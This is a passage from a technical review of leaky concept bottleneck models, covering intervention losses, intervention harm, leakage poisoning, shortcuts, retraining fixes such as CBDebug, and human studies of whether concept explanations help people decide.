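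Some older methods do something similar. Independent training fits the label predictor only to true concept values, and Espinosa Zarlenga treats it as the limit of L_int as λ_int becomes very large. CEMs are usually trained with RandInt, which corrects each concept to its true value with a probability of 25%.

In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) trained another model with concept vectors using a loss closer to L_int, the "prior error". It also measures the label loss with true concept values, but only after removing the information that leaks from the individual photograph. The copying model's L_int is zero because its side channel gives the right species whatever the user enters. Without the side channel, its loss would be at least 0.811 bits, while a model that used the chest could reach 0.5. A loss like the prior error therefore penalises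 a model for ignoring its concepts, which L_int does not do directly.

### Why minimising the loss maximises sufficiency

Espinosa Zarlenga proves that minimising L_int is equivalent to maximising I(Y;R|C), the information that the residual adds to the true concepts. The proof has three steps:

1. After all the corrections, the label predictor receives the true concepts and the residual, (C, R).
2. If L_y is cross-entropy, the expected loss is H(Y|C,R) plus a penalty for any difference between the predicted and true label probabilities. A label predictor that can represent the true probabilities can reduce this penalty to zero. For a given concept encoder, the lowest possible loss is therefore H(Y|C,R).
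3. This entropy equals H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C). The first term depends only on the data, so the encoder can lower the loss only by raising I(Y;R|C).

The model computes the residual from the input, so the residual can add at most I(Y;X|C), the information the input adds. A model that reaches this limit meets the sufficiency condition. In the bird example, the minimum loss is 0.5 bits with an empty side channel and 0 with one that carries the eyebrow.

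The theorem assumes that a correction sets a concept to its true value and leaves a separate residual in place. It also assumes that the loss is cross-entropy, the label predictor is flexible enough, and training finds the minimum loss over the whole data distribution.

Real models satisfy these assumptions only partly. The experiments used a linear label predictor, which cannot identify a species like B unless the side channel supplies the combination of chest and eyebrow. Training also uses a limited set of photographs, so a side channel could memorise their labels, which would bring L_int close to zero on the training set but be of little use on new birds. Finally, the theorem applies to L_int alone, whereas the full objective balances it against two other losses.

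### Why localisation might follow

The theorem doesn't show that L_int produces localisation, and the copying model shows that a low L_int is not enough. Optimising localisation directly would mean estimating mutual information among hundreds of units, which is probably intractable. Espinosa Zarlenga instead suggests that localisation follows from simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn the simpler of several solutions that fit the data equally well.

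When the model trains on corrected concepts, the label predictor receives the true value of "striped chest", so the side channel has to supply only the eyebrow. In the copying model, the side channel must detect both the chest and the eyebrow and combine them. If training favours the simpler arrangement, the side channel will learn the eyebrow, and the label predictor will learn to read the chest from the chest score. A user's correction then changes a value that the label predictor relies on.

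This is a hypothesis, and which arrangement is simpler depends on the photographs. If species A nearly always appeared over water, the water might be easier to detect than the eyebrow, and simplicity bias would then favour copying. Whichever is simpler, another reason to expect some localisation is that the true concept values contain no encoder errors, so a label predictor can lower L_int by using them whenever the side channel leaves some doubt about the species. This reason no longer applies if the side channel can identify every training example.

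Espinosa Zarlenga tested the idea on an ordinary image classifier with no concept loss, assigning each of 22 neurons in its second-to-last layer to a concept. To calculate L_int, the training procedure replaced these neurons' values with the true concept values. It left the rest of the layer unchanged, so the 22 neurons did not form a bottleneck.

The trained network became more accurate as it received more true concept values. Its neurons had also come to predict their assigned concepts, with a mean area under the ROC curve (ROC-AUC) of 80.8%, where chance is 50%. This probably happened because the same label predictor handles both corrected and ordinary predictions. Once the label predictor has learned to treat a neuron as a signal for "black wings", the network can improve its ordinary predictions by making that neuron respond to black wings.

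Although the network had no concept loss, L_int still used the concept labels of every training example, so this method doesn't reduce the annotation needed. In the 2025 experiments, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues likewise found that their model stayed highly intervenable without a concept loss as long as they kept the prior error. Both results support the view that training on true values ties particular units to particular concepts, but they don't show that the remaining units contain no information about those concepts.

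### Results on birds with 22 concepts

The main experiments used the incomplete version of CUB with 22 concepts. Several leaky models already responded well to corrections, including CEMs trained with RandInt and Hybrid CBMs with a small side channel. Others barely responded, including jointly trained logit CBMs, Hybrid CBMs with 500 extra units, and CEMs trained without RandInt. When Espinosa Zarlenga repeated the test with all 112 concepts, every model improved with corrections, though the CEM without RandInt improved very little. A design that responds to corrections with a complete concept set can therefore fail to respond with an incomplete one.

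Adding L_int to the training loss made all the unresponsive models respond to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga tried weights of 0, 1, 5 and 10 for L_int and chose the one with the best validation accuracy across the whole series of corrections, which was 5 for the large Hybrid CBM.

The table compares that model with a strict one, an independently trained soft CBM. It also includes three models from the 2025 experiments, which used the same incomplete task and the same training settings.

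| Model | Species right before corrections |
|---|---|
| Strict CBM, trained independently | 47.6% |
| Soft CBM, trained jointly | 56.5% |
| Opaque network | 71.4% |
| Hybrid CBM without L_int | 72.1% |
| Hybrid CBM with 500 extra units and L_int | 73.3% |

The Hybrid CBM with L_int was 25.7 points more accurate than the strict model and predicted the named concepts about equally well, with a mean ROC-AUC of 93.65% against 93.90%. After several corrections, it was also more accurate than the strict model with all 22 concepts corrected. The Hybrid CBM without L_int was nearly as accurate before corrections, so most of the gain in accuracy comes from the side channel, while L_int makes the model respond usefully to corrections.

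The size of that response depends partly on how the dataset defines a true concept value. On processed CUB, the concept labels describe the species, so each correction gives the model a clue about the bird's species. Annotations of individual photographs are a harder test. Verghese and colleagues used such annotations to train Hybrid CBMs on their 80 sets of 50 concepts. Correcting all 50 concepts raised the average label loss by 0.0198 when the models were trained without L_int, and lowered it by 0.0019 when they were trained with it. Average accuracy before corrections was almost unchanged, at 77.94% without L_int and 78.21% with it.

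L_int stopped full corrections from doing harm on average, but they then helped only a tiny amount. It also raised the mean squared error of the concept predictions from 0.141 to 0.156. A builder whose annotations describe individual cases, as medical annotations usually do, should expect results closer to these than to the large improvements on processed CUB.

### Results on other datasets

Espinosa Zarlenga repeated the experiments on four more tasks, each difficult in a different way.

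| Task | Concepts | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AwA2 (animals) | 9 of 85 | Very incomplete concept set |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 143, labelled by AI models | Noisy and incomplete annotations |
| CUB with its full attribute list | 312 | Complete set, but noisy annotations |
| SUN (scenes) | 102 | 717 kinds of scene, with about 20 pictures of each |

On all four, L_int made models highly intervenable if their extra information survived a correction, as it does in a Hybrid CBM.

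L_int couldn't do the same for a model that keeps the extra information in its concept scores. On AwA2, a jointly trained soft CBM with L_int started out more accurate than the strict model, but its accuracy fell as it received true concept values. The same thing happened in the bird example, where the chest score carried the eyebrow signal. The loss can reward a model for storing the missing information where corrections don't affect it, but the model needs a place outside the concept scores to store it.

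L_int may also need to be combined with another technique on datasets like SUN, which has so few pictures of each kind of scene that a side channel can easily memorise the training examples. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore also trained versions that randomly switched off 75% of the side-channel units, which pushes the label predictor to use the concepts. Kalampalikis and colleagues use a similar method to limit reliance on a side channel, but they switch off the whole channel at once.

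### Comparing the largest weights

Successful corrections show that a model uses its concepts, but not that it uses them as a strict model does. To test this, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the weights in the linear label predictors of the strict model and the Hybrid CBM, counting how many of the five inputs with the largest weights for each species were the same in both models.

| Models compared | Average overlap, out of 5 |
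|---|---|
| Two strict models with different random starting points | 4.45 |
| Strict model and Hybrid CBM with L_int | 4.31 |
| Strict model and Hybrid CBM without L_int | 2.01 |

The strict model has 22 inputs, while the Hybrid CBM has 522. Five inputs drawn at random from the 522 would share an average of about 0.05 inputs with the strict model's top five. The difference between 4.31 and 4.45 was not statistically significant, and the pattern held for lists of other lengths. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why the Hybrid CBM should not count as interpretable if the strict model does.

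The result is good evidence that L_int makes the label predictor rank the named concepts much as a strict model does. This is expected, because both label predictors learn from the true values of the same 22 concepts. But the test covers only the largest individual weights, so it provides little evidence about how much the side channel contributes.

Suppose the five largest concept weights for a species are all 2, so that together these concepts can add at most 10 to its score. Each of the 500 side-channel units has a value of 1 or −1 and a weight of 0.1, far too small to rank in the top five. If their values vary independently, the units typically shift the score by about 0.1 × √500, or 2.2, slightly more than one of the top concepts. If they all move together, they can shift it by 50. Training adjusts all the units to improve the same prediction, so there is no reason to expect them to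 cancel out.

The ranking also depends on the scale of the inputs. If every side-channel value were ten times larger and its weight ten times smaller, the predictions would be identical, but the side channel would look less important.

Other work confirms that many units with no clear meaning can together produce a prediction. *VLG-CBM* (2024) proves that a linear classifier given enough random combinations of a network's features can approximate any linear classifier trained on the features themselves. The expected error falls linearly with the number of combinations and reaches zero when there are as many combinations as features. ResNet-18, the image network in Espinosa Zarlenga's main experiments, produces 512 features, so 500 random combinations would remove about 98% of the error. A trained side channel of that size has ample capacity to predict the species without any named concept.

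*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports the same effect in practice. As the number of random combinations grew, accuracy approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck. Models with learned concepts did only marginally better than models with the same number of random combinations.

### How much comes from outside the concepts

The accuracy figures are more informative than the weights. The Hybrid CBM and the strict model predict the named concepts about equally well and rank them almost identically, so the 25.7-point accuracy gap must come from outside the strict model's path from concepts to label.

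The jointly trained soft CBM, which has no side channel, gives a rough idea of where the Hybrid CBM's gain over the strict model comes from. It reached 56.5%, about 9 points more than the strict model. Those points probably come from information leaking through the concept scores and from a label predictor that has adapted to the encoder's errors. That leaves about 17 points of the Hybrid CBM's gain for the side channel. The split is approximate because the figures come from separate experiments, and the Hybrid CBM may gain different amounts from each source.

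If the Hybrid CBM's concepts alone would be no more accurate than the strict model's, its side channel must change the label for at least a quarter of the birds. The Sidechannel Independence Score could check this directly. Debot and Marra list the largest weights and also compare the total weight on concepts with the total weight on side-channel units. Such totals would detect 500 small weights, though they too depend on the scale of the units.

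This is consistent with the results on corrections. Debot and Marra note that a model can respond strongly to its concepts while its side channel still carries a lot of information about the label. In the eyebrow model, which does both, correcting the chest always gives the right species, but the explanation "striped chest" leaves out the feature that separates A from the other striped birds.

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the Hybrid CBM uses unnamed information, but replies that the strict (non-leaky) model's explanations are also partial and its predictions are much worse. Comparing the two, Espinosa Zarlenga writes, "we struggle to see an argument for selecting the non-leaky CM".

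This reply is convincing for a user who wants the right species and a way to correct mistakes, because the strict model misidentifies more than half the birds and a full explanation of a wrong answer is little help. The reply is less convincing for a user who wants to know what a prediction depended on. The Hybrid CBM shows the same kind of concept list whether the named concepts or the 500 extra units determined the label, so the user can't tell from the list alone which predictions to check.

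These two models are also not the only options. As discussed above, many of the strict model's errors probably come from its concept encoder or its simple label predictor, so this comparison probably overstates how much accuracy a model loses by being strict.

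## Checking corrections made a few at a time and on unfamiliar data

L_int trains a model to predict well after a user has corrected every concept. But a model may have hundreds of concepts, and few users will correct them all. Someone checking a scan will probably correct the two or three that look wrong or matter most. The tests in *Measuring What Matters* therefore set a budget, the maximum number of concepts a user can correct for each input.

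It also matters which concepts the user corrects. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that an earlier method for choosing them needed 12 corrections on average to halve the label error, compared with 43 for random choice. In both cases the user works for some time with a mix of corrected and uncorrected concepts, and L_int does nothing to make the predictions good in that state.

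### Intervention harm

Verghese and colleagues measure the effect of correcting a set of concepts, S, by the change in the average label loss:

η(S) = R_S − R_∅

R_∅ is the average loss before any correction. R_S is the average loss after the user sets the concepts in S to their true values and leaves everything else, including the side channel, unchanged. If η(S) is above zero, the corrections made the predictions worse. This is called intervention harm. The harm is at the endpoint if S contains every listed concept, and partial if S contains only some.

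Correcting a concept's value can make the prediction wrong if the label predictor has learned to compensate for the concept encoder's mistakes. Suppose the label is whether a bird has black wings, and half the birds do. The concept encoder misreads the wings whenever the bird is backlit, which happens in one photograph in ten. One side-channel unit detects backlighting, so it acts as an error flag. The label predictor reverses the wing score whenever the flag is on, and so labels every bird correctly.

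| Photograph | Share | Wing score | Error flag | Label before correction | Label after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | Right | Off | Right | Right |
| Backlit | 10% | Wrong | On | Right | Wrong |

When a user corrects the wing value for a backlit bird, the flag stays on and the label predictor reverses the correct value. Accuracy falls from 100% to 90%, and the model is wrong about exactly the birds whose wing values the user corrected.

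This model meets both conditions for benign leakage exactly. Sufficiency holds because the true wing colour determines the label, so neither the photograph nor the side channel can add information about the label, and both sides of the condition are 0 bits. Localisation holds because the true wing colour carries 1 bit about the label and the wing score also adds 1 bit, since the flag alone reveals nothing about the label but the flag and score together determine it.

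The conditions describe the information the label predictor receives in normal use, and a correction changes what that information means. During training, "black wings, flag on" always meant that the wings were not black. After a correction it means that they are, and the label predictor can't tell the two situations apart. Training with L_int would penalise this use of the flag. The model could then drop the flag, which would give 90% accuracy before corrections and 100% after them. It could also store the wing colour in the side channel, which would make every label right, but the user's corrections would have no effect.

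### The theorem

Verghese and colleagues prove that this kind of harm has no upper limit. For any allowed gap in sufficiency, however small, and any amount of harm, however large, there is a model that satisfies localisation exactly and stays within the gap, but for which a user's correction to its concept causes more than that amount of harm.

Their proof uses a numerical label, Y = C + b·U, where C is the named concept, U is an unlisted feature and b is greater than 1. C and U are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The concept encoder is wrong with probability p. The side channel records whether U differs from the predicted concept, not U itself. The label predictor recovers U by combining the side channel's value with the predicted concept.

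Before a correction, the label predictor still gets U right when C is wrong, so the label is off by 1. Correcting C removes that error but spoils the comparison, so the predictor gets U wrong and the label is off by b. With p at 1% and b at 10, the correction raises the average squared error from 0.01 to 1. The sufficiency gap is 0.08 bits for any b, so increasing b can make the harm arbitrarily large without changing the gap.

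In this construction the errors get larger but the share of wrong labels stays at 1%, so the harm would not appear in an accuracy figure. The error-flag example shows that accuracy can fall too.

Espinosa Zarlenga, who co-wrote the later paper with the theorem, had already written in the June 2026 position paper that no property of the concept representations alone can guarantee that a model responds well to corrections, since the response also depends on the label predictor. The theorem makes this caveat precise. It means that a builder can't certify a model by measuring sufficiency and localisation, and needs to test the corrections themselves.

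### Harm that disappears by the end

Testing only the endpoint can miss the problem. Species B, from the ceiling test, has a striped chest or a yellow eyebrow but not both. Suppose that in one photograph in ten, blur makes the concept encoder get both features wrong. A bird with only a striped chest then appears to have only a yellow eyebrow. That is still exactly one of the two features, so a label predictor that applies the rule labels the bird correctly.

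If the user corrects only the chest, the concepts describe a bird with both features, and the model predicts that it is not a B. Correcting the eyebrow as well makes the label right again. Accuracy goes from 100% to 90% and back to 100%. L_int is zero for this model because every prediction is right once both concepts are correct. The model has no side channel, so strict models can have this fault too.

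Verghese and colleagues give a similar but more general explanation of why partial corrections can do harm. Correcting one concept score leaves related scores and the side channel unchanged, which can produce a combination that was rare or absent in the label predictor's training.

### Penalising each harmful step

To reduce partial harm, Verghese and colleagues add a monotonic intervention loss, L_mono, which penalises any single correction that raises the label loss. For each small batch of training examples, the procedure is:

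1. Choose at random how many concepts the user has already corrected, from none to all but one.
2. Put the concepts in random order and set that many of them, starting from the front, to their true values.
3. Calculate the label loss, correct the next concept in the order, and calculate the loss again.
4. If the loss rose, add the increase to the penalty. If it fell or stayed the same, add nothing.

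As a formula,

L_mono = E[max(0, ℓ_{S∪{i}} − ℓ_S)],

where ℓ_S is the label loss for one example with the concepts in S corrected, and i is the next concept. For species B, correcting the chest raises the loss for one photograph in ten, so L_mono is above zero even though L_int is not.

Sampling is necessary because a list of 50 concepts allows about 28 quadrillion correction steps. The experiments sampled five steps per batch, and in a separate test, sampling more brought little further benefit. The penalty L_mono can change the side channel and the label predictor but not the concept scores. Otherwise the model could reduce the penalty by predicting the concepts less accurately, and concept errors did rise when the researchers removed this restriction.

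L_mono is meant to be used with L_int, because a low L_mono shows that corrections do little damage, but not that they help. The copying model, whose side channel determines the species by itself, has an L_mono of zero because no correction ever changes its predictions.

### How often and how much

The synthetic study used five named concepts and 2 to 15 unlisted ones. With only five concepts to correct, Verghese and colleagues could test all 32 combinations of corrections and all 120 orders in which to make them. Without L_int or L_mono, 84% of the orders passed through a harmful state. L_int made the fully corrected predictions better than the uncorrected ones, but partial harm remained. Adding L_mono cut the largest partial harm by up to 99.7%. At moderate weights for both losses, label accuracy changed by at most 0.043 percentage points.

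For the bird photographs, they trained three Hybrid CBMs on each of the 80 sets of 50 concepts described earlier. They tested every model on the same 512 random correction orders.

| Training | Orders with a harmful step | Largest partial harm | Species right before corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| L_int | 91.2% | 0.0054 | 78.21% |
| L_int and L_mono | 51.4% | 0.0004 | 78.11% |

Adding L_mono lowered accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, leaving it slightly higher than in models trained with neither loss. It also reversed about two thirds of the increase in concept error that L_int had caused.

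Many orders count as harmful, but the harm is very small. An order counts as harmful if the average loss at any intermediate point is more than 0.00000001 above its starting value. The "largest partial harm" is the largest rise in loss at any point on any of the 512 orders, averaged over the 80 concept sets. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a rise of 0.0054 would lower the probability of the correct species from 60% to 59.7%. With L_mono, it would fall to 59.98%.

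However, these are averages over 2,374 test photographs, and a doctor corrects concepts for one patient at a time. A correction that makes almost no difference on average may still make some right labels wrong and some wrong labels right. A builder should therefore also count how many predictions go from right to wrong after one, two or three corrections.

The harm may also be small because these models hardly use their concepts. With L_int, correcting all 50 concepts lowered the loss by only 0.0019, equivalent to raising a probability of 60% to about 60.1%. This would happen if a side channel already supplied most of the information. Concept Channel Importance, which measures how much the concepts contribute to the predictions, could show whether it did.

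Harm was greater when the concept set was less complete. On the bird photographs, a one standard deviation increase in the incompleteness score was associated with increases of 0.13 standard deviations in endpoint harm, 0.08 in the largest partial harm and 0.19 in the share of harmful orders. These associations are statistically clear but weak. Completeness explains only about 4% of the variation in the share of harmful orders, and the choice of training losses mattered far more. In the synthetic study, endpoint harm and the share of harmful orders also rose as the unlisted concepts became more important, but the largest partial harm did not.

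L_mono is a limited guide to real use because it samples corrections at random, whereas users choose them for a reason. Some random combinations are also impossible, such as wings that are both black and brown, so harm measured on them may never affect anyone. Correcting related concepts together, as Koh and colleagues did, avoids some of these combinations.

Another way to make corrections more reliable is to limit the extra information in the concept scores. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a penalty for this purpose and reports that accuracy then rose with every additional group of corrected concepts. The groups were chosen at random, so accuracy could rise steadily on average even if some corrections lower it when made in certain orders.

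### Leakage poisoning

So far the new photographs have resembled the training data, but corrections could be especially valuable for inputs that don't. For example, an X-ray may be too noisy for the model but still readable by a radiologist, who can correct the concepts the model got wrong. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that a side channel can prevent such corrections from working, an effect they call leakage poisoning.

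The two-feature birds show how this happens when only the chest is on the concept list. A linear label predictor adds the chest score and an unlabelled eyebrow unit, each normally 0 or 1, and predicts "A" if the total is above 1.5. If noise from a camera fault drives the eyebrow unit to 3 for every bird, the model labels every bird an A and is right 25% of the time. Correcting the chest doesn't help, because even a plain chest gives a total of 3. A strict model with the same corrections would label 75% of the birds correctly.

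Corrections protect a soft CBM from this problem because they replace its scores with fixed values. Once the user has corrected every concept, the label predictor receives the same input for a noisy photograph as for a clean one. In a model with a side channel, or a concept embedding model (CEM), information from the photograph still reaches the label predictor after the corrections. The model can use this information to make up for missing concepts, but it also contains the noise.

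Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested this on processed CUB by setting up to 10% of the colour values in each photograph to their minimum or maximum. A post-hoc CBM with a residual identified the species in 71.8% of clean photographs and 4.3% of noisy ones. With all 112 concepts corrected, it identified the species in 88.1% of clean photographs but only 50.3% of noisy ones. The 112 concept values are enough to determine the species, so the difference must come from the residual.

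Bounded intervenability is a proposed minimum standard for concept corrections. After a user corrects any set of concepts, on any kind of data, the model should be at least as accurate as the best possible predictor that knows only the corrected values. In the example of birds with two features, the minimum accuracy is 75% after a user corrects the chest feature.

### A side channel that closes when the model is unsure

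The mixture of concept embeddings model (MixCEM) reduces the influence of unnamed information when it is uncertain about a concept. Its developers had noticed that concept predictions become much less certain on unfamiliar pictures, so uncertainty can signal that a picture is unfamiliar.

Like a CEM, a MixCEM has a "present" and an "absent" vector for each concept, but it builds each one from two parts:

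vector = global part + (1 − H(p))·residual part

The global part is the same for every photograph, while the model computes the residual part from each photograph. H(p) is the entropy, in bits, of the predicted probability p that the concept is present. The model keeps 92% of the residual at a probability of 99%, 53% at 90%, and 3% at 60%. After training, the builder adjusts the probabilities so that they better match how often the model is right.

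When a user corrects a concept, the model selects the vector for the true value. If the model's prediction was uncertain, that vector is almost entirely global, and the correction works much as it would in a strict model. With a confident prediction, the residual can still supply information that the concept list lacks.

Training uses the prior error and RandInt, both described earlier. It also removes residuals at random so that the label predictor learns to work without them.

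On clean photographs, MixCEM was about as accurate as a CEM, identifying 74.5% of the birds in the incomplete version of CUB compared with the CEM's 74.4%. Its concept predictions were slightly worse, with a mean ROC-AUC of 87.2% compared with 89.4% for the CEM.

MixCEM's main advantage appeared when users corrected concepts on unfamiliar data. On noisy animal pictures with only 9 of the 85 concepts, it was up to about 48 points more accurate than a CEM and 41 points more accurate than IntCEM, a CEM designed to learn from corrections during training. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues shrank the pictures to a quarter of their size and corrected all the concepts, MixCEM was up to about 20 points more accurate than both. Its gains over IntCEM were smaller on a task that moved from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers.

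Without corrections, MixCEM was still unreliable on noisy photographs. With 5% noise, it correctly identified 29.7% of the birds in incomplete CUB, compared with 24.1% for the CEM. Both identified nearly three quarters correctly when the photographs were clean.

It usually met the standard of bounded intervenability, but fell short on CIFAR-10 and in part of the CelebA test, where Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues blame unreliable concept labels. It also depends on an expert who can still read the picture. If noise hides a bird's wings from the expert too, the expert can't correct the wing colour, and the unwanted information may get through.

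### Shortcuts in the unnamed part

MixCEM's gate also depends on the model becoming less certain when something is wrong. A clear photograph of a bird in an unusual place may not trigger it, because the model can still be confident about the chest and wings. The side channel can then stay open and respond to the background.

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails elsewhere. Suppose that among birds with striped chests, 95% of species A and 5% of the others appear over water. A side channel that detects water lets the model classify 97.5% of all birds correctly. In a new region where the background is unrelated to species, accuracy falls to 75%, the same as for a strict model that uses only the chest. The explanation is "striped chest" in both regions, so the user can't see what went wrong.

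Sufficiency rewards this shortcut, because in the training data the water provides some of the information that the concepts lack. L_int rewards it too, because the water improves predictions on the training photographs even after the user has corrected the chest.

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate concern, but replies that they affect neural networks in general. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that treating them as leakage could obscure their source and separate concept-based models from existing research on robustness. This is a fair point about the cause, since a strict model's concept encoder can also use the background, for instance by scoring "webbed feet" as present whenever it detects water. But a user can look at the bird's feet and correct that score, whereas a side-channel unit has no name and no true value to check it against. Shortcuts may be no more common in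 a model with a side channel, but they are harder to find there, and a correction won't remove them.

MixCEM had mixed results on TravelingBirds, a version of CUB in which the background predicts the species during training but not in the test. With an incomplete concept set, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that MixCEM did better than the other models with and without corrections, and that it beat IntCEM by more than 10 points when they corrected every concept. With a complete set and no corrections, soft CBMs and Hybrid CBMs handled the change of background better than MixCEM. The researchers suggest that fixed concept representations help because they block information unrelated to the concept.

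### Removing a concept and retraining

Correcting one prediction doesn't stop the model from using the same shortcut on the next photograph. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) tested a longer-lasting repair, which is to remove the unwanted concept from the model and retrain it. They used models that find their own concepts or take them from a written list, so a user can see and reject a concept such as "beach".

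Six people reviewed the concepts of two kinds of model. PIP-Net used 100 to 200 typical image patches as concepts, while the post-hoc CBM used roughly 10 to 30 written ones. The table gives worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of label and background that the model handles worst, such as waterbirds on land. Waterbirds and MetaShift are image datasets with known shortcuts.

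| Model | PIP-Net: Waterbirds / MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM: Waterbirds / MetaShift |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.9% / 52.4% | 25.8% / 84.5% |
| Concepts removed | 74.4% / 55.0% | 13.9% / 73.9% |
| Removed, ordinary retraining | 72.5% / 53.3% | 33.2% / 84.4% |
| Removed, retraining with CBDebug | 79.4% / 57.3% | 51.9% / 89.3% |

Removal alone made the post-hoc CBM worse. Enouen and Galhotra suspect that the model had relied so heavily on the shortcut that it made little use of its few other useful concepts. Ordinary retraining has a different weakness. The training data still contain the shortcut, so after users removed concepts such as "beach", "harbor" and "lake", the retrained model used "water" instead.

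Their own method, CBDebug, changes the training data. It first uses the original model to score every picture for the rejected concepts, then gives more weight to pictures that go against the shortcut. Suppose waterbirds and landbirds are equally common, and 95% of each appear on their usual background. Waterbirds on land make up 2.5% of the data, but would make up 25% if background and label were unrelated, so each of these pictures gets a weight of 10, while waterbirds on water get a weight of about 0.5. Finally, CBDebug adds images of rejected concepts to some pictures that fit the shortcut, for example by mixing bamboo into a picture of a waterbird on water.

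The gains varied a lot, with a standard deviation across sessions of 16 points for the post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds. In that setting, reweighting without the added images did slightly better than the full method. The repair can also lower overall accuracy. When a language model chose the concepts to remove on CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. CBDebug also treats a concept as unwanted for every label, so it can't handle a cue that is a shortcut for one species and a real feature of another.

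The main obstacle to correcting a model with a side channel is that users can only reject concepts they can inspect. They can't mark "water" for removal if it is spread across 500 unlabelled units. But the reweighting step needs only a score for each picture's background, which doesn't have to come from the model being repaired. A builder who suspects a particular shortcut could label it separately, reweight the training data and retrain the whole model, including the side channel. The side channel would then gain much less from detecting water. Enouen and Galhotra did not test this, so the builder would still need photographs with unusual backgrounds to check whether it had worked. Such photographs, ideally from places the training data don't cover, also offer the best chance of finding an unsuspected shortcut.

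## Testing whether partial explanations help people decide

Most tests so far have taken corrections from dataset annotations and treated them as right by definition. Real users misjudge concepts, overlook the model's mistakes and sometimes ignore the concept list, so we need experiments with people to find out whether an explanation helps them decide.

### What a sound test needs

An experiment to test whether partial explanations help people decide needs at least four groups. One works unaided, one sees the model's label, one sees the label and the concepts, and one can also edit the concepts. The unaided group is needed to tell whether the model helped at all, and the label-only group is needed to tell whether people gained from the explanation or just from the label.

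The model must also be wrong on some items, because people who copied a perfect model would always be right. Even then, a rise in overall accuracy can mislead. Suppose there are two possible labels and the model is right on 80% of items. If an explanation makes people 5 percentage points more likely to accept the model's label, whether right or wrong, they gain 4 points of accuracy on the items it got right and lose 1 on the others. Their overall accuracy rises by 3 points, though they are no better at telling good advice from bad. Researchers therefore need to report accuracy separately for the items the model got right and wrong.

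*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which written explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that people overruled hardly changed, at 40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them.

The main outcome should be the accuracy of people's final decisions. Ratings of satisfaction or trust are a poor substitute, since people can like an explanation without making better decisions.

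### Phishing emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues ran two studies with all four groups and 705 participants. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people told two species of sparrow apart in photographs. Everyone classified ten items without feedback, and the model was right on eight of them. It used six concepts in each study, three supporting each label. The bird concepts were visible features such as "white throat", while email concepts such as "time pressure" and "operational tone" took more judgement.

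| Support | Emails | Sparrows | Sparrows the model got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% | 74% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% | 85% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% | 90% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% | 89% |

For emails, people did better with any of the three kinds of support than with none, and the three did not differ significantly. For sparrows, both groups that saw concepts did significantly better than the unaided group, but not significantly better than the label-only group. The best groups reached 83%, only 3 points more than they would have scored by copying every label.

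The best evidence for concept explanations comes from the emails that the model got wrong. On these, people who saw only the label were right 55% of the time, compared with 68% for people who also saw the concepts. That made the second group about as accurate as people with no support, so the concepts seem to have offset the effect of a wrong label. But the 13-point difference only just reached significance, and the group with editable concepts did not do significantly better than the label-only group.

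The sparrow study did not replicate this result. Its overall figures imply that participants' accuracy on birds the model got wrong was roughly 70% with no support, 55% with the label and 50% with concepts shown. Each participant saw only two such birds, and none of these differences was significant. The clear gains came from birds the model got right, where people had good advice to follow.

The concept groups had another advantage. Before starting, they read a definition of each concept and learned which label it suggested. The other groups had no such guide, and in the sparrow study they had only three example photographs of each species. Someone who has just learned that a striped chest suggests a Savannah sparrow may do better even without the model's concept scores. Testing a group that received the guide but no concept scores would show how much of the gain came from the guide.

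Uneven exclusions also make the sparrow results harder to interpret. The study excluded 196 people for failing an attention check, 130 from the unaided group and only 9 from the group with editable concepts. Those who remained in the unaided group may have been unusually attentive, which would make the model look less helpful than it was.

### What people did with the editing

About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did so (31 of 87 in the email study and 30 of 86 in the sparrow study). The others mostly edited concepts that the model had wrong. Participants changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones in the sparrow study, compared with 22% and 9% in the email study. Simulations usually assume that users correct every wrong concept and leave every right one unchanged, so they show what a model could gain from an ideal user.

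In the sparrow study, participants classified 88% of birds correctly when they edited at least one concept and 79% when they edited none. Excluding people who never edited raises the editing group's accuracy from 83% to 86%, significantly above the label-only group's 79%. On emails, editing made no significant difference.

The 86% figure covers only people who chose to edit, and they may have been more careful to begin with. Based on the overall figures, those who never edited were right about 77% of the time. The label-only group presumably included some equally disengaged people, but nobody could identify and remove them. Bogani and colleagues reply that self-selection is unlikely to explain everything, because excluding people who never edited brought no comparable gain in the email study. This supports their case only a little, since careful people may benefit more when the features are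 easy to see.

Overall trust in the model did not differ significantly between the groups with support, whether or not they saw concepts. Participants who edited agreed less than the label-only group that the system could outperform a novice, with medians of 3.5 against 4 for emails and 4 against 5 for sparrows, on a scale from 1 to 7. They may have judged the model more realistically because they had seen its mistakes.

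Errors in the concepts may also lead people to reject a correct label. In an exploratory analysis of the sparrow study, people who could see but not edit the concepts tended to reject more correct labels when more concepts were wrong. People who could edit them showed no such tendency. The difference between the groups was significant, although the trend in the first group was not significant by itself. If the pattern is real, editing lets people correct the concepts and still accept the correct label.

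Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept explanations are most likely to help when people find the task hard, the concepts are easy to identify and users engage with them. The two tasks differed in both difficulty and clarity of concepts, so the studies can't show how much each matters.

### How many concepts people can use

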